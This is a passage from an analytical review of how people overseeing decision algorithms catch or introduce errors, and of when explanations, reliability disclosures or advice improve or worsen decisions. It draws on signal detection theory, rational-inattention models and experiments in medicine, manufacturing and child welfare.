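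The formula also implies that a person improves on the algorithm, as complementarity requires, only if p is greater than f / (d + f). In the example, that threshold is 6.3% without the explanation and 7.4% with it. If the algorithm is wrong 7% of the time, team error is 6.8% without the explanation and 7.2% with it, so adding the explanation makes the person's review increase errors instead of reducing them. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, d was 0.28 and f was 0.22, so the radiologists could have improved on the suggestions only if more than 44% of the suggestions had been wrong, but only 27% were.

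These calculations assume that d and f stay fixed as p changes, which is probably not quite true. The errors that remain in a better algorithm are probably the harder ones, so people will catch fewer of them. People who rarely see the algorithm fail may also overrule it less often. The break-even point applies only to the people and the algorithm it was measured for, so an organisation should measure it again after an upgrade.

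Δd and Δf can also be negative. An explanation that mainly persuades people to accept the output leads them to catch fewer errors and overrule fewer correct decisions. It therefore helps when the algorithm is accurate and does harm when it is not, the reverse of the example above.

### When one error costs more than the other

Overruling a wrong "no disease" prevents a missed case, and overruling a correct one creates a false alarm. When the output is "disease", overruling it prevents a false alarm if it is wrong and creates a missed case if it is correct. When one of these errors is more harmful than the other, d and f need separate values for each output.

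Suppose an algorithm screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 80 of them, along with 500 healthy people. An explanation next to each flag leads doctors to dismiss 200 more of the false flags and two more of the correct ones, so they make 198 fewer errors. But if a missed case does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the two extra misses do as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, and the explanation prevents only 200. The explanation helps overall only if a missed case does less than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

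The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines how likely an error must be before a doctor should overrule the algorithm. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, she should overrule an all-clear once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 11, but dismiss a flag only when that chance exceeds 10 in 11. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the general result that the best user of a yes-or-no classifier applies a different threshold to each output. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to overrule both outputs will tend to improve their decisions on all-clears and worsen their decisions on flags.

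### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how an observer separates a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, where the signal is evidence that the algorithm has gone wrong. The overseer needs accessible, timely cues and has to notice and then interpret them. Prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of stepping in affect that interpretation.

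The theory separates two things that both affect d and f, sensitivity and threshold. It assumes that a person feels some degree of suspicion about every output. In the basic version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with a classifier, suspicion of wrong outputs and suspicion of correct ones follow bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the degree of suspicion at which the person overrules the algorithm. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false override rate. Only greater sensitivity lets people catch more errors without overruling more correct outputs.

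In the illustrative example, the explanation raises sensitivity from 1.53 to 1.75, so people get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. But their threshold for overruling also falls, from 2.05 to 1.75 standard deviations above the average for correct outputs. When the algorithm errs 5% of the time, the best threshold with the explanation is 2.56. At that threshold, people would catch only 21% of the errors but overrule just 0.5% of the correct outputs. Team error would be 4.5%, compared with 5% for the algorithm alone and 4.7% for the best that people could do without the explanation.

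All of the harm in the example therefore comes from the threshold. Instead of removing the explanation, an organisation in this position could persuade its staff to overrule less often.

How readily people should accept advice depends on whether they or the algorithm are better at the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with the same two quantities and finds that a neutral threshold is best when person and algorithm are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the algorithm is more accurate but can hurt when the person is more accurate. Overall accuracy can hide where people set their threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares an algorithm that recommends an answer with one that helps users weigh hypotheses. The recommendations shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence, while the hypothesis-based design kept it close to its level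 without an algorithm.

### Errors that person and algorithm share

The catch rate is limited because people and algorithms often get the same cases wrong. In a hypothetical example, the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time and a person working alone is wrong 25% of the time. If their errors are independent, the person would be right about 75% of the cases that the algorithm gets wrong, and their own judgement could catch at most that share of its errors. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, the person might be right about only 20% of them. Even someone who overruled every error they could recognise would leave a team error of 5% in the first situation and 16% in the second. The separate error rates of person and algorithm are the same in both situations, so an organisation has to compare their decisions case by case to tell which situation it is in.

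A person and an algorithm are likely to make some of the same errors when they look at the same input, since a faint tumour is hard for either to detect. They share fewer errors when one has information the other lacks.

An explanation can show that an output rests on something irrelevant, which gives a person reason to doubt it even if they can't judge the case themselves. This can help them catch errors they would otherwise miss. However, an output can be correct even when the reason for it is bad. If a disease is rare, an all-clear is probably correct even if its heatmap makes no sense, and a doctor who overrules it will probably introduce an error.

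Where people and the algorithm share few errors, an organisation can benefit from combining their judgments without explaining the algorithm's decisions. *Beyond AI advice* proposes that a person and an algorithm judge each case independently, and that a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. The algorithm is then overruled only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the other and of the algorithm, they catch 49% of the algorithm's errors (0.7 × 0.7) and overrule 9% of its correct decisions (0.3 × 0.3). If the algorithm alone errs in 20% of cases, the team errs in 17.4%. The second person is needed in 38% of cases, and the gain shrinks if the people tend to make the same errors as the algorithm.

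### Explanations written by language models

Most of the older experiments used heatmaps or importance scores. Several from 2026 use explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read and may be more persuasive.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations of advice from an algorithm that combines several types of input. The explanations significantly reduced the false override rate, from 30.1% to 25.4%. The catch rate went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Overall, people relied on the advice appropriately in 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points more of the trials, depending on how the algorithm presented the advice. The paper warns against concluding from this gain that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The explanations mostly made people more likely to accept the advice. If we take both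 changes at face value, such an explanation reduces error as long as the algorithm is wrong less than about two-thirds of the time.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reported less favourable results. Participants who saw only the prediction already followed accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones. Explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions as much as on accurate ones, and in some cases more. They did not improve participants' accuracy, and fewer participants outperformed the algorithm when the explanations were persuasive.

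An equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong outputs should still help a little when the algorithm is usually right. If acceptance of both rises by four percentage points and the algorithm errs in a quarter of cases, team error falls by two points. The result is evidence that the milder explanations didn't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it doesn't prove that they were worthless, because an experiment could easily miss an effect that small.

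The most encouraging recent result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which gave people an algorithm's predictions on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The algorithm was right 60% of the time. With its predictions alone, people were right 48.5% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. Their accuracy was 47.0% when probabilities were added, 55.5% with explanations by experts, and 72.5% with explanations by a language model, the only condition in which they beat the algorithm.

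In that condition, the catch rate was 47.5% and the false override rate was 10.8%. The formula then gives an error of 0.4 × 0.525 + 0.6 × 0.108 = 27.5%, which matches the measured accuracy. The paper's figures imply that people who saw only the prediction replaced at least 19% of the correct answers, since fewer false overrides could not have lowered their accuracy so far below the algorithm's. The explanations therefore cut false overrides by nearly half, if not more, but people who saw them still missed more than half of the algorithm's errors.

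Explanations may have worked so well here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check a written argument against the question. The language model's text may also have contained reasoning that went beyond the prediction, in which case some of the gain came from better advice.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, measured unusually directly how often people doing their own jobs caught an algorithm's errors and how often they overruled its correct decisions. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All of them saw a photograph of a faultless board and the algorithm's quality score from 0 to 100, and they were randomly assigned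 to see these with or without a heatmap of the suspected defect. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one, again with or without a heatmap. Nobody was told how accurate the algorithm was.

The published accuracy figures imply that the algorithm was wrong on five images in each experiment. This makes it possible to apply the formula.

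| | Factory workers, without → with heatmap | Radiologists, without → with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's error rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 86.4% → 96.9% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| False override rate | 6.5% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 17.9% |
| Team error (calculated) | 6.7% → 1.4% | 29.1% → 21.0% |

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help people catch more of the algorithm's errors and overrule fewer of its correct decisions, and the heatmaps did both among factory workers. But the higher catch rate accounts for only about 0.3 of the 5.2 percentage points by which team error fell. The rest came from workers less often rejecting boards the algorithm had correctly passed or passing boards it had correctly flagged. When an algorithm errs 2.5% of the time, lowering the false override rate by one percentage point reduces team error as much as raising the catch rate by 39 points.

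The radiologists caught fewer errors with the heatmap, although the paper reports no test of that difference and each catch rate is based on only five images. They also overruled fewer of the algorithm's correct decisions, which more than made up for the additional errors they missed. On these figures, the heatmap would do harm only if the algorithm were wrong more than 58% of the time. So the heatmap becomes more valuable as the algorithm improves, unlike the explanation in the illustrative example.

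With the heatmap, the factory workers did better than the algorithm alone, which erred on 2.5% of boards. The radiologists with the heatmap made about twice as many errors as the algorithm, but they missed fewer lesions. The algorithm missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms. The radiologists missed an average of 0.7 lesions with or without the heatmap, and raised about 14 false alarms without it and 10 with it. Keeping the radiologist is therefore worthwhile only if a missed lesion is worse than about eight false alarms without the heatmap, or five with it. The heatmap was an improvement however the two kinds of error are weighted, and it didn't slow the radiologists down.

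Lesions and defects were more common in these experiments than they would be in ordinary practice, where a larger share of the algorithm's correct outputs would be all-clears. The tendency to overrule an all-clear would therefore matter more there.

Expertise seems to have contributed modestly to the factory result. When the researchers repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and faultless boards) by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the workers.

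### Overruling an algorithm that people think they understand

Staff at a large fashion company reacted differently. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with employees who decided how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared an interpretable algorithm with an opaque one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque algorithm's recommendations more often than the interpretable one's, and made better decisions with them.

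A shipment can be too large or too small by any amount, so this experiment doesn't yield a catch rate or a false override rate. But employees with the interpretable algorithm overruled it more and performed worse, which suggests that many of their changes were false overrides. In 31 interviews with 14 employees, the researchers found a pattern they call overconfident troubleshooting. People who could see how the algorithm worked overestimated their understanding of complex processes and rejected recommendations as a result.

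The interviews suggest another explanation. The company had involved respected colleagues in developing and testing the algorithm, and DeStefano et al. argue that this can make people more willing to accept recommendations they cannot inspect. If so, the opaque algorithm's advantage may have depended partly on their involvement, and a company that simply bought an opaque algorithm might not get the same result.

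In other experiments, being able to inspect an algorithm hardly affected how much people relied on it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that greater interpretability does not necessarily lead people to rely more on an algorithm's predictions. The paper's own two experiments, with 1,511 participants, had similar results. Participants estimated how likely it was that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Some learned which variables mattered in the algorithm's predictions generally, some learned which ones mattered in its prediction for that couple, and some learned neither.

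The measure of reliance was how far people moved from their own estimate towards the algorithm's. Neither kind of interpretability robustly increased it. Telling people the true outcome after each couple had a larger and more reliable effect on reliance, but accuracy barely improved, because feedback led some participants to move past the algorithm's estimate and others to move away from it. People whose estimates got worse when they followed the algorithm trusted it less and often went against its next prediction. Any algorithm that makes uncertain forecasts will occasionally give a bad recommendation, so this reaction leads people to overrule more correct predictions even when the algorithm is working as well as it should.

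### Resisting faulty scores without an explanation

People can also catch errors made by an algorithm that comes with no explanations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marked the highest-risk cases for investigation by default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. A technical fault fed the algorithm incorrect data, so staff sometimes saw a miscalculated score.

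Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that carried the label, but 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault, so they rejected mistaken labels more often than correct ones. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others.

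"Correct" here refers to the score that the algorithm would have given with the right data, which is itself a fallible forecast. The pattern could also have arisen without anyone noticing an error. Staff who ignored the score and judged each call on its merits would have treated a dangerous case as dangerous whatever the screen displayed. Staff did pay some attention to the score, because the investigation rate for cases that qualified for the label rose from 58% to 71% once the algorithm was in use, but they also seem to have relied heavily on their own judgement.

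The staff had a second source of information. They heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm was introduced. The fault corrupted the algorithm's inputs but not theirs, so there was little reason to expect their errors to overlap with the ones it caused. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether an explanation would have helped. It might have exposed the fault, or staff might have trusted its summary of the data and stopped looking at the records.

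### Disclosing where the algorithm is weak

An organisation can also tell people how reliable an output is without giving reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether a person's income was above or below $80,000. The algorithm was right on 32 of the 40 cases (80%). Different groups of participants saw different amounts of information about its reliability.

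| Information provided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No algorithm | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the statement that the algorithm is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with the algorithm's confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than the group without an algorithm. Their gains over the prediction alone were 3.5 and 2.5 points, but the paper doesn't report a direct test of these differences.

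The single figure of 80% seems to have lowered people's threshold for accepting a prediction. It made them more likely to accept correct predictions, and their acceptance of wrong ones rose by a similar amount, though that second increase wasn't statistically significant. Information about the individual case did more, roughly doubling the odds that people would accept a correct prediction without significantly changing how often they accepted wrong ones.

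That second result is an average of two opposite effects. The researchers had chosen the eight wrong predictions so that four had a suitably low reliability figure and four had a misleadingly high one. A low figure reduced the odds of accepting the wrong prediction by about 40% to 45%, while a high figure raised them to between two and three times what they were with the prediction alone. Disclosing reliability figures can therefore only be as useful as the organisation's knowledge of where its algorithm fails, and that knowledge may be poor. The researchers' method for predicting the algorithm's errors was right only 66% of the time.

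Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing the algorithm's accuracy for similar people calibrates trust slightly better than showing a confidence figure. The groups shown each measure didn't differ significantly, so a company that already has confidence figures has little reason to replace them on this evidence.

### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people working with an algorithm did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the algorithm. The results did not differ significantly between experiments that provided explanations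 and those that didn't.

The researchers suggest that the field should put less emphasis on explanations, but their result does not support going that far. An average across experiments can be near zero because explanations do nothing, or because they help in some settings and harm in others. The measurements above favour the second reading. The comparison was also mostly between experiments with different tasks and participants, which is a much weaker test than showing people the same output with and without an explanation.

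*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same three researchers two years later, pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The overall results hardly changed. People with an algorithm outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two, person or algorithm alone, by 0.35. This time, though, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002).

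However, that gain is P − T, not the value of transparency. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also used language models to screen the papers and extract the numbers, and made only small checks themselves. For now, the finding is little more than a reason to run more controlled experiments on written explanations.

### Why the findings differ

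Whether people and an algorithm do better together depends a good deal on which is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the algorithm, but fell short of the algorithm by 0.54 when the algorithm was better. One set of experiments found the same pattern across two tasks, using the same design and equally accurate algorithms. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the algorithm 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the algorithm 73% and the combination 69%.

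The bird result implies that people caught at least 63% of the algorithm's errors, because a lower rate could not have produced 90% accuracy even if they never overruled a correct decision. With the hotel reviews, people must have overruled more correct decisions than incorrect ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. That fits the framework of Guo, Ustun and Hullman, in which an uninformed person has no basis for judging an explanation.

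The algorithm's error rate determines which effect of an explanation matters. When the algorithm is accurate, most of the value comes from fewer false overrides, so an explanation that reassures people can be useful even if it doesn't help them find any errors. The factory was close to this case. The same reassurance is dangerous when the algorithm is poor. The fashion company's employees instead overruled the algorithm more, which was harmful because its recommendations were good.

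The remaining difference is whether the person can use the explanation to check the answer. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with a photograph of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. But a person can't use a list of the variables behind a prediction about a second date to check it, because the outcome is still in the future. The same distinction appears with language models. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources, which people can look up, made them more likely to reject the incorrect ones.

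An explanation may also make some errors easier to catch than others. A heatmap shows a radiologist where the algorithm suspects a lesion, so she can look there and dismiss a false alarm. If the algorithm overlooked a lesion, the heatmap is unlikely to mark it, and she has to find it without help. This would fit the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not change the number of missed lesions. A hospital that mainly wants to catch missed lesions might do better to pay for a second, independent reading.

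## Attention, effort and reliance

Checking an algorithm's output takes effort, and people with a long list of cases can't check everything. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, participants hardly looked at the chart of case attributes. An explanation helps only if people read it, and reading it takes time they could have spent on the case itself.

Rational inattention is the economic theory of how people make this trade-off, and it goes back to a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. A person starts with a belief about the state and can learn more through effort. She chooses what to look into and how thoroughly, and she stops when learning more would take more effort than it is worth. A doctor, for example, might read old records, order a test or study an image for another minute.

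The standard version measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no question where the chance of a yes is p, entropy is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the person is certain and highest when p is 50%. An inquiry takes effort equal to λ times the average fall in entropy it produces, where λ is the effort needed per unit of entropy reduction. We can think of a tired or hurried doctor as having a higher λ.

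The theory separates *decision quality*, the expected payoff of the final decision, from *net payoff*, which is decision quality minus the cost of the person's effort. The person maximises her net payoff, but the organisation usually sees only the decisions. A hospital can count missed cancers, but it can't easily tell how hard each radiologist looked. The value of transparency, O − T, also leaves out effort. The boxes in the eye study by Djoumessi and colleagues mainly saved time, so their clearest benefit was to net payoff.

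### Errors and effort with two possible states

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply rational inattention to a person who makes a yes-or-no decision with an algorithm's help. The state is good or bad, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the basic version, a negative output proves that the state is bad, while a positive output makes the good state more likely without proving it. The person can then inquire further before she decides.

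Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a disease, and λ is such that e^(1/λ) = 4. Without the algorithm, she investigates only if she initially puts the chance of disease between 20% and 80%. She continues until she is 80% sure one way or the other (in general, e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)), and then acts. Outside that range, she acts on her initial belief without investigating. Within it, she puts in more effort when she is more uncertain at the start, but her accuracy is always 80% because she stops at the same level of certainty.

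If 250 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the algorithm clears 500 healthy patients, each of the other 500 has a 50% chance of disease.

| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 183 | 50 |
| False alarms | 17 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 90% |
| Effort, as an index | 100 | 156 |

The algorithm halves the errors but triples the false alarms. Without it, most patients look healthy at the outset, and the doctor treats only 83 patients. With it, she is completely unsure about 500 patients and treats half of them. She also works harder, because 500 very uncertain cases take more effort to resolve than 1,000 fairly clear ones.

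Boyacı and colleagues prove that neither accuracy nor net payoff can fall in this model. In the basic version, missed cases can't increase either, but false alarms can when the initial chance of disease is low. Effort can also increase, but only if the disease was initially less likely than not. This tends to happen when inquiry is mentally demanding, though not so demanding that the doctor makes none. In a variant where a negative output leaves some doubt, missed cases can also rise, and effort can increase even if the disease was initially likely. An algorithm bought to relieve overstretched staff may therefore require more mental effort from them.

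The model's reassuring result about accuracy treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. In the table, the algorithm prevents 133 missed cases and adds 33 false alarms, so it does harm overall if a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a missed case. That conclusion applies when the organisation weighs the errors this way and the doctor does not, because a doctor who did would inquire and decide differently.

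### A test for harmful advice

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) generalise the result by proving that when there are only two states, an algorithm's advice never lowers decision quality, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. The proof requires the effort of inquiry to equal the average fall in some measure of uncertainty, which need not be entropy.

Their proof starts from a function G. For any starting belief b, G(b) is the decision quality that results when the person does whatever inquiry maximises her net payoff and then acts. Advice replaces her one starting belief with several possible ones, which average out to the original. If it has two possible messages, with probabilities t and 1 − t, and they lead to beliefs b₁ and b₂, then it does no harm as long as:

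t G(b₁) + (1 − t) G(b₂) ≥ G(t b₁ + (1 − t) b₂)

A function of beliefs is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Chen and colleagues prove that if G is convex, no advice can lower decision quality from any starting belief. If G is not convex, some advice with two possible messages will lower it from at least one starting belief.

For the doctor in the table, G(p) is the largest of p, 1 − p and 0.8, which makes it convex. It falls from 1 to 0.8 as the chance of disease rises from zero to 20%, stays level up to 80%, and then rises back to 1. The algorithm moved her belief from 25% to either zero or 50%, which raised average quality from 0.8 to 0.9.

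With two states, all possible beliefs lie on a single line. Advice can make one state seem more or less likely and change how much the person inquires, but it can't redirect her from one question to another.

The guarantee for two states depends heavily on the assumption about how much effort it takes to gather information. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a laboratory test would settle the matter at an effort worth 0.15 of a correct decision. Without advice, the doctor orders the test, so decision quality is 1 and her net payoff is 0.85. If an algorithm that is right 90% of the time gives its prediction first, acting on the prediction yields 0.90 and ordering the test still yields 0.85, so she skips the test. Her net payoff rises by 0.05, but decision quality falls by 0.10. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the test takes the same effort however sure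 she already is. For many real inquiries, such as a phone call or a biopsy, the effort is closer to fixed than to shrinking with the remaining uncertainty.

### How advice can stop a useful inquiry

When there are three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even under the theorem's assumption about cost. Chen and colleagues show this with the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment helps low-risk patients a little and severe cases a lot, but harms patients with a contraindication. The prior probabilities are 0.3 for low-risk, 0.6 for contraindicated and 0.1 for severe. The cost of inquiry is the fall in entropy, with λ = 1. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

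| Type of patient | Number | Payoff from treating one | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

Without advice, the doctor investigates before deciding. She finds most of the severe cases and almost half of the low-risk patients, and treats very few of those whom treatment would harm. Decision quality is 0.364 per patient. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating leaves a net payoff of 0.120.

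The advice is an alert that identifies every severe case and never gives a false alarm. When it appears, the doctor treats the patient immediately. When it doesn't, the patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being contraindicated. Treating without further inquiry would be too risky, and inquiring is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor sends every patient without an alert home untreated. Decision quality falls by 17.6% to 0.300, but her net payoff rises to 0.300 because she no longer spends any effort.

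As the table shows, the net loss arises because 133 low-risk patients each lose a benefit of 1. This outweighs the gains from finding the 14 severe cases that the doctor would have missed, worth about 43 in total, and from saving nine contraindicated patients from harmful treatment, worth about 26. The alert contains no errors and the doctor interprets it correctly, so neither overreliance in the usual sense nor a misleading output caused the net loss.

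Before the alert, the severe cases made it worthwhile for the doctor to investigate, and low-risk patients benefited. With entropy costs and λ = 1, the doctor starts investigating only if the average of e^(payoff from treating) across her patients is greater than 1. Before the alert, this average is 2.85, and the severe cases contribute 2.01 of it. Among patients without an alert, the average is 0.94, so she does not investigate them. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown.

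Because 0.94 is close to 1, making inquiry slightly easier would restart it, but only on a small scale. With λ halved to 0.5, decision quality is 0.533 without the alert and 0.505 with it, so the alert still lowers decision quality by about 5%.

Giving the alert only after the doctor has investigated looks more promising. If she investigated as before, she could then treat all 100 severe cases along with the 133 low-risk patients she had found. Decision quality would be about 0.407, higher than with early advice or no advice. This works only if she doesn't count on the alert. If she knew it was coming, she would have no reason to look for severe cases herself and would again stop investigating.

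In this example the doctor is at least better off herself. Chen and colleagues prove that this always holds when the effort of an inquiry is calculated from entropy, but not for every other measure of uncertainty. In their counterexample, they keep the same treatment payoffs, change the prior and the advice, and replace entropy with a quadratic measure. Advice then lowers decision quality by 22.5% and net payoff by 21.1%. The doctor can't avoid this loss by ignoring the advice, as an ideal decision-maker could, because the effort an inquiry takes in this model depends on what she already believes, and she can't unlearn the advice. The investigation she would have done without it now takes more effort.

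Many decisions amount to putting a case in the right category. Chen and colleagues prove that if all categories are equally important and mental effort is measured using entropy, advice can't lower decision quality, however many categories there are. With three categories, this holds even when some are more important than others.

With four categories, advice can lower decision quality. In one example, a correct classification is worth 30 in each of three urgent categories and 5 in a routine one, and the prior chance that a case is routine is 62%. Without advice, the person concentrates entirely on telling the urgent categories apart and never classifies a case as routine. The advice raises her estimate of the chance that a case is routine to 70% in four cases out of five and lowers it to 30% in the fifth. When her estimate is 70%, she classifies 85% of cases as routine and spends less effort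 on telling the urgent categories apart. This attention dilution lowers decision quality from 4.594 to 4.567, or 0.6%. The loss is small and matters mainly because it proves that the guarantee for three categories does not extend to four.

### More informative advice

Making the algorithm better informed can worsen decisions before it improves them. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that has this effect. As in the garbling argument, advice is "more informative" if someone who has it could reproduce the less informative advice from it.

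In the first stage of the path, the algorithm gives the harmful advice in a growing share of cases and no advice in the rest. In the second, it reveals the true state in a growing share of cases and gives the harmful advice in the rest. In the treatment example, decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300 in the first stage, then rises to 0.600 in the second, the level the doctor would reach if she always knew the patient's type. The algorithm has to reveal the type in about 21% of cases before decisions are as good as they were without advice.

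Quality can take much longer to recover. Chen and colleagues also plot a case with a safe option that pays 3 in every state and two risky options that pay 6 in one extreme state and −12 in the other. Quality there falls from 5.36 to 4.42, then rises to 5.72. On these figures, the algorithm has to reveal the state in about 72% of cases for quality to return to 5.36.

This result applies to one path, and others avoid the dip. If the algorithm revealed the patient's type in a growing share of cases and gave no information in the rest, decision quality in the treatment example would rise in a straight line from 0.364 to 0.600. Advice can lower decision quality when it is strong enough that the person stops investigating but too weak to replace what they would have learned.

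### Making advice easier to interpret

These results compare different pieces of advice, all of which the person understands immediately and without effort. To study interpretation, Chen and colleagues hold the advice fixed and add an earlier stage in which the person decides how much effort to spend working out what it means. She can read it carefully, skim it or ignore it before making her own inquiry. Greater transparency could plausibly reduce the effort needed to understand the advice.

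They prove two things about this extended model. First, if inquiry has an entropy cost and the convexity test fails, then for some prior and some two-message advice, a person who can interpret the advice at no cost will do so fully and make worse decisions than without it. Second, lowering the cost of interpretation can lower decision quality.

The treatment example shows why. If reading the alert takes more effort per unit of information than investigating the patient, the doctor ignores the alert and decision quality stays at 0.364. If reading it takes no effort, she reads it and stops investigating, which lowers decision quality to 0.300 and leaves low-risk patients worse off.

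Between those extremes, making advice easier to interpret can either improve or worsen decisions. In a numerical example, the person chooses a number from 1 to 3 and loses more the further it is from the true one. Decision quality is 3.71 when interpreting the advice takes so much effort that she ignores it. As interpretation gets easier, quality drops to a low of about 3.45, then recovers slightly to 3.47 when interpretation takes no effort. When it takes moderate effort, she takes in enough of the advice to stop inquiring, but not enough to make up for the lost inquiry. An organisation that had already made its algorithm moderately easy to interpret would gain a little from making it easier still, but its decisions would remain worse than with advice nobody could understand.

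The second result shows that easier interpretation can do harm, but not that it usually does. When there are two states and the cost assumption holds, even half-understood advice can't make decisions worse than no advice, because the theorem covers every possible signal, including a blurred version of the original. But the theorem doesn't establish that each further reduction in the cost of interpretation improves decisions.

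Interpretation also has a narrow meaning here, because the person already knows how reliable each message is and only has to work out which one she has received. Many explanations are instead meant to help people check whether an output is correct. They reduce the effort of inquiry, which lowers λ. From a given starting belief, a lower λ can never reduce decision quality, because a person gathers at least as much information when it takes less effort to get. An explanation that helps the doctor understand the algorithm's conclusion may therefore lead her to investigate less, while one that helps her test the conclusion should lead her to investigate more.

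In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose the opposite shape, an inverted U in which explanations help up to a point and then overwhelm the user. Their model assumes that decision quality rises and then falls as the amount of information increases. They support their predictions with simulations, so the inverted U follows from the formula and parameters they chose and is not a finding about people.

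### Experiments on the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort when deciding whether to engage with a task or rely on the algorithm. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose whether to engage, and that the explanations in those experiments hadn't made engaging any easier.

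In a hypothetical example, a correct answer is worth 1 and the algorithm is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer without checking is worth 0.80. The effort of solving an easy problem unaided subtracts 0.15, as does the effort of checking an explanation. Either option is worth 0.85, so people engage with the problem whether or not they get an explanation. On a hard problem, the effort of solving it unaided subtracts 0.50, which leaves 0.50, while checking an explanation is still worth 0.85. People therefore accept the algorithm's answer, errors included, unless they have an explanation to check, so the explanation reduces overreliance only on the hard problem.

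The same arithmetic predicts that people will check less as the algorithm improves. If it is right 90% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 0.90 and checking is still worth 0.85, so people stop checking. If checking would have caught every error, team accuracy then falls from 100% to 90%. Higher stakes make checking worthwhile again. If a correct answer is worth 2, accepting is worth 1.80 and checking 1.85.

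Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who tried to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated algorithm.

- In the first study, with 340 people, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. On harder ones, people who saw an explanation relied on wrong predictions less than people who saw only the prediction.
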